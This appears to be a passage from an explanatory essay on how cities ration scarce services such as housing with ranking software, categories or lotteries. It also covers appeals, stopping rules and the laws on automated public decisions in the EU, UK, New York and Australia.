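Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that strict ranking becomes more unequal in relative terms as resources get scarcer. In their model, an agency sorts people into categories and helps everyone in the highest category first, then everyone in the next, until it reaches a category it can't fully serve. The people in that category have an equal chance of getting what is left.

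Suppose the city sorts its 1,000 homeless people, half of them over 50, into three categories. The top category contains 90 people over 50 and 10 younger people. The second contains 210 over 50 and 190 younger, and the third contains 200 over 50 and 300 younger.

| Flats available | Over-50s housed | Under-50s housed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 300 | 39% | 21% | 18 points | 1.9 |
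| 100 | 18% | 2% | 16 points | 9 |

As flats become scarcer, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 9. A city that reports only the gap could say its system was becoming fairer, even though hardly any homeless 30-year-olds would get a flat.

As an alternative, Moon and Guha consider giving each category a fixed share of the supply. If the top category got 50 of the 100 flats, the second 30 and the third 20, the city would house about 14% of the over-50s and 6% of the under-50s. The ratio between the two rates would stay at 2.2 even if only 50 flats were available. However, with 100 flats, half of the people in greatest need would stay on the street, while strict ranking would house them all.

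A ratio of nine isn't unjust in itself, since older people may be in more danger outdoors. But scarcity also makes mistakes in the ranking more harmful. Someone whom the city wrongly puts in the second category still gets a home if there are 500 flats, but gets nothing if there are 100.

### What the software would replace

The city needs to compare the ranking software with how it already shares out flats. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, point out that critics usually compare algorithms with a person using discretion, whereas American social programmes mostly ration help by written categories. Policymakers choose a few facts to count, turn continuous measures into categories, such as income below a limit, and decide which combinations get priority. They do this by hand, often without stating what outcome the priorities are meant to improve.

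Their main example is the waiting list for housing vouchers, which pay part of a poor household's rent. An earlier version of the argument, *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (Johnson and Zhang, 2019), reports that local housing authorities tend to rank veterans above households that spend more than 30% of their income on rent. Anyone can read that rule, but few authorities explain it, and helping people with unaffordable rents seems closer to the purpose of a voucher. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the later paper, the priority categories mix old ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local people and concern for health. Groups with political influence can get themselves added to these categories, but people with addictions rarely can, even though they may be at high risk of homelessness.

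A later study by Zhang and Johnson examined more than 1,000 local policies. Many agencies set no explicit priorities, especially in rural, conservative areas, according to Zhang's summary, which the blog Faceless Bureaucrat (2023) reproduces. Procedures that seem neutral can also favour the better-off. NLIHC (2020), an American housing coalition, describes research on the plans of 59 Michigan housing agencies, some of which removed applicants from the waiting list if they didn't answer a letter sent to their last address. Poorer households are more likely to miss the letter because they move more often while they wait.

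Johnson and Zhang conclude that predictive algorithms could narrow some inequalities, because a model has to rank people by a stated outcome, such as the risk of homelessness, and can use existing records instead of making each applicant prove their eligibility. Wang and colleagues find this analysis insightful but doubt that it favours machine learning. An agency can also test a written rule against its results, and simple formulas that officials can work out by hand are often about as accurate as a model. They also cite the first COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States, where the authorities used age as a rough guide to risk but put health workers near the front partly out of gratitude. People could understand those categories, argue about them and guess when their turn would come.

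Lotteries are another option, and many cities already use them. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* gives odds of one in 592 in recent New York lotteries for privately owned affordable flats. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. A lottery gives nobody priority for being ill, but it also doesn't require anyone to judge which of two very similar people needs a home more.

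One sensible way to allocate 100 flats might be to use a few published categories, based partly on data about who comes to harm, and hold a lottery in the category where the flats run out. The vendor's score would have to do better than both this method and the present rules on the outcomes the city chose. A questionnaire with fixed points isn't automatically safer than a model. The Markup found that Los Angeles's survey-based scoring system gave Black and Latino people lower priority scores.

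### Planning as an argument

Elected councillors should then choose the target and the threshold in public, because they can be held to account for the choice. If the vendor or an analyst chooses, the dispute about aims that the city wrote down at the start gets hidden in a technical setting. The councillors also need to hear from people who know things that aren't in the records.

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described planning as an argumentative process in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution. In an essay the year before, Rittel had written of a "symmetry of ignorance", meaning that the knowledge a wicked problem requires is spread among many people, and nobody's professional status guarantees that they know more of what matters than the others do. A homeless man may know that people avoid a certain shelter because of thefts, while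 a housing officer may know that landlords refuse tenants with dogs.

In 1970, Rittel and Werner Kunz also proposed a way to record such arguments, which they called "issue-based information systems". People write down an issue as a question, the positions on it, and the arguments for and against each position. An argument can raise a new issue. For the city, one issue might be "Should time spent on a friend's sofa count as homelessness?" One position is "yes, after a month", and an objection is that nobody can verify the length of the stay, which raises the issue of what proof to ask for. A councillor who joins two years later can use the record to see which objections the city considered and which it ignored, though the record doesn't settle the issues.

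Rittel's approach relies on argument, which favours people with time and confidence, and anyone who benefits from delay can keep the argument going. A city with people sleeping on the street in January needs a deadline for deciding. The approach is most useful for choices that are hard to reverse once the software is running, such as the target it optimises.

People without technical training can help decide whether and how to use an AI system. Allegheny County uses a model to rank homeless people for housing by predicting events such as a stay in jail, a psychiatric admission or repeated emergency visits. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to explain each stage of the system's design to county workers, service providers and homeless people. Participants gave specific criticisms of the objective, the data and the way staff used the scores. The objective would matter to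 them because a person who stays out of jail and avoids hospitals may score low even if living outdoors is very dangerous for them.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) went further in a project with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For every donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings like votes. When tested on past donations, the system would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had. The participants also came to understand the system better. This is some of the best evidence that participation can change what an algorithm does, but everyone involved wanted to give food away. A fraud investigation would be a much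 harder test. The participants also didn't need to persuade one another, although Rittel thought such problems should be worked out through argument.

Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed published work and interviewed practitioners, and found that AI project teams usually consult people about particular features and rarely let them make the main decisions. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare recipients got some inputs removed but couldn't stop a project it opposed. Before inviting anyone to take part, a city should say which decisions are still open, including whether to buy the software. If it has already signed the contract, a consultation may still improve the forms and explanations, and the city should present it as limited to those.

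### Appeals and a reason to stop

Every ranking will misjudge somebody, so the city needs an appeals process before it has a final list. Applicants should be able to see the facts the system used, correct them, and add information the form has no box for, such as a violent former partner who lives near the flat on offer. Whoever hears the appeal needs the authority to change the result and the time to read the file. In Los Angeles, according to The Markup, case managers can press for housing when they think a survey score understates how desperate someone's situation is. This helps people with unusual problems but favours those with persistent case managers, so the city should record who gets an exception and why.

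The city should budget for appeals from the start. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants appeal each year and each case takes four hours, the city needs 800 hours of staff time, about half of one full-time job, which a city with 100 flats to give away can afford. With those hours in the budget, the city can check before signing whether the vendor's system would still save money.

Finally, before it sees any results, the city should write down what would make it end the project. For example, it could decide to stop if after 18 months no more tenants have stayed housed than under the old rules, if reviewers overturn more than a fifth of contested scores, or if the vendor refuses to let outsiders test the model. To apply the first condition, the city needs a fair comparison, such as a trial or staged roll-out. The exact figures matter less than setting them in advance, because a team that has spent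 two years on a model can nearly always find a reason to continue for another year.

The decision to stop should belong to someone who doesn't run the project. The city also has to decide what it will go back to if the project stops. If the old rules removed people for not answering letters, the city should fix that whether it keeps the software or not.

### What the law requires

Courts and legislatures have made parts of this procedure compulsory, but each rule covers only some of the failures.

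The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. The article covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, so in Europe it would apply to something like Robodebt's online debts.

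The words "based solely on" seemed to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a city that nearly always follows a housing score may be making automated decisions even though an official signs the letters. This reasoning covers decisions that people review in name only, but it doesn't address whether the system's target was well chosen.

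SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people for possible benefit fraud. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because of the system's secrecy. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government wouldn't disclose the risk model, and people didn't learn that the system had flagged them, so neither they nor the court could check it for discrimination. The judgment gives people a strong argument against secret scoring, but it still allows a government to use a similar system with better safeguards and doesn't require that system to help anyone.

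The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and helping public authorities decide who gets essential benefits and services. Developers must manage risks, check their data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it, and public bodies must first assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties address poor data, missing documentation and some unequal errors, but they don't require a city to show that the software works better than a lottery. The Act also isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's simple averaging.

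These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this list of uses to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author keeps up to date. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the amendments kept the Act's core requirements. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using a housing score in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

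Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which a homelessness score would probably include, still face tighter limits. The safeguards apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can further specify what that means. The safeguards probably don't cover the government's housing-benefit risk scores, because council staff review each claim before changing it.

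New York City has a narrower rule for employers. Since July 2023, a firm that relies substantially on software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to check whether the people selected turn out to be good at the job, so software that picked applicants at random would score very well. Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

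Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government, although the Royal Commission recommended one in July 2023. The government has given its Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says the bill would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review compulsory across federal services. The government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Meanwhile, automation may be spreading. Santow and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow automated decisions with few safeguards.

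Other Australian proposals address the conduct of officials. Andrew Wilkie's *Robodebt must never happen again* (2025) describes a bill that would set higher standards for those who run social security and require more compassionate debt collection. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced in August 2025 and lists no later stage. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reports on an earlier government bill that would make it an offence to withhold reasonable help from the Ombudsman's investigators. None of the European rules on automated decisions covers withholding such help, but Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because this happened, since the Ombudsman was already investigating in 2017.
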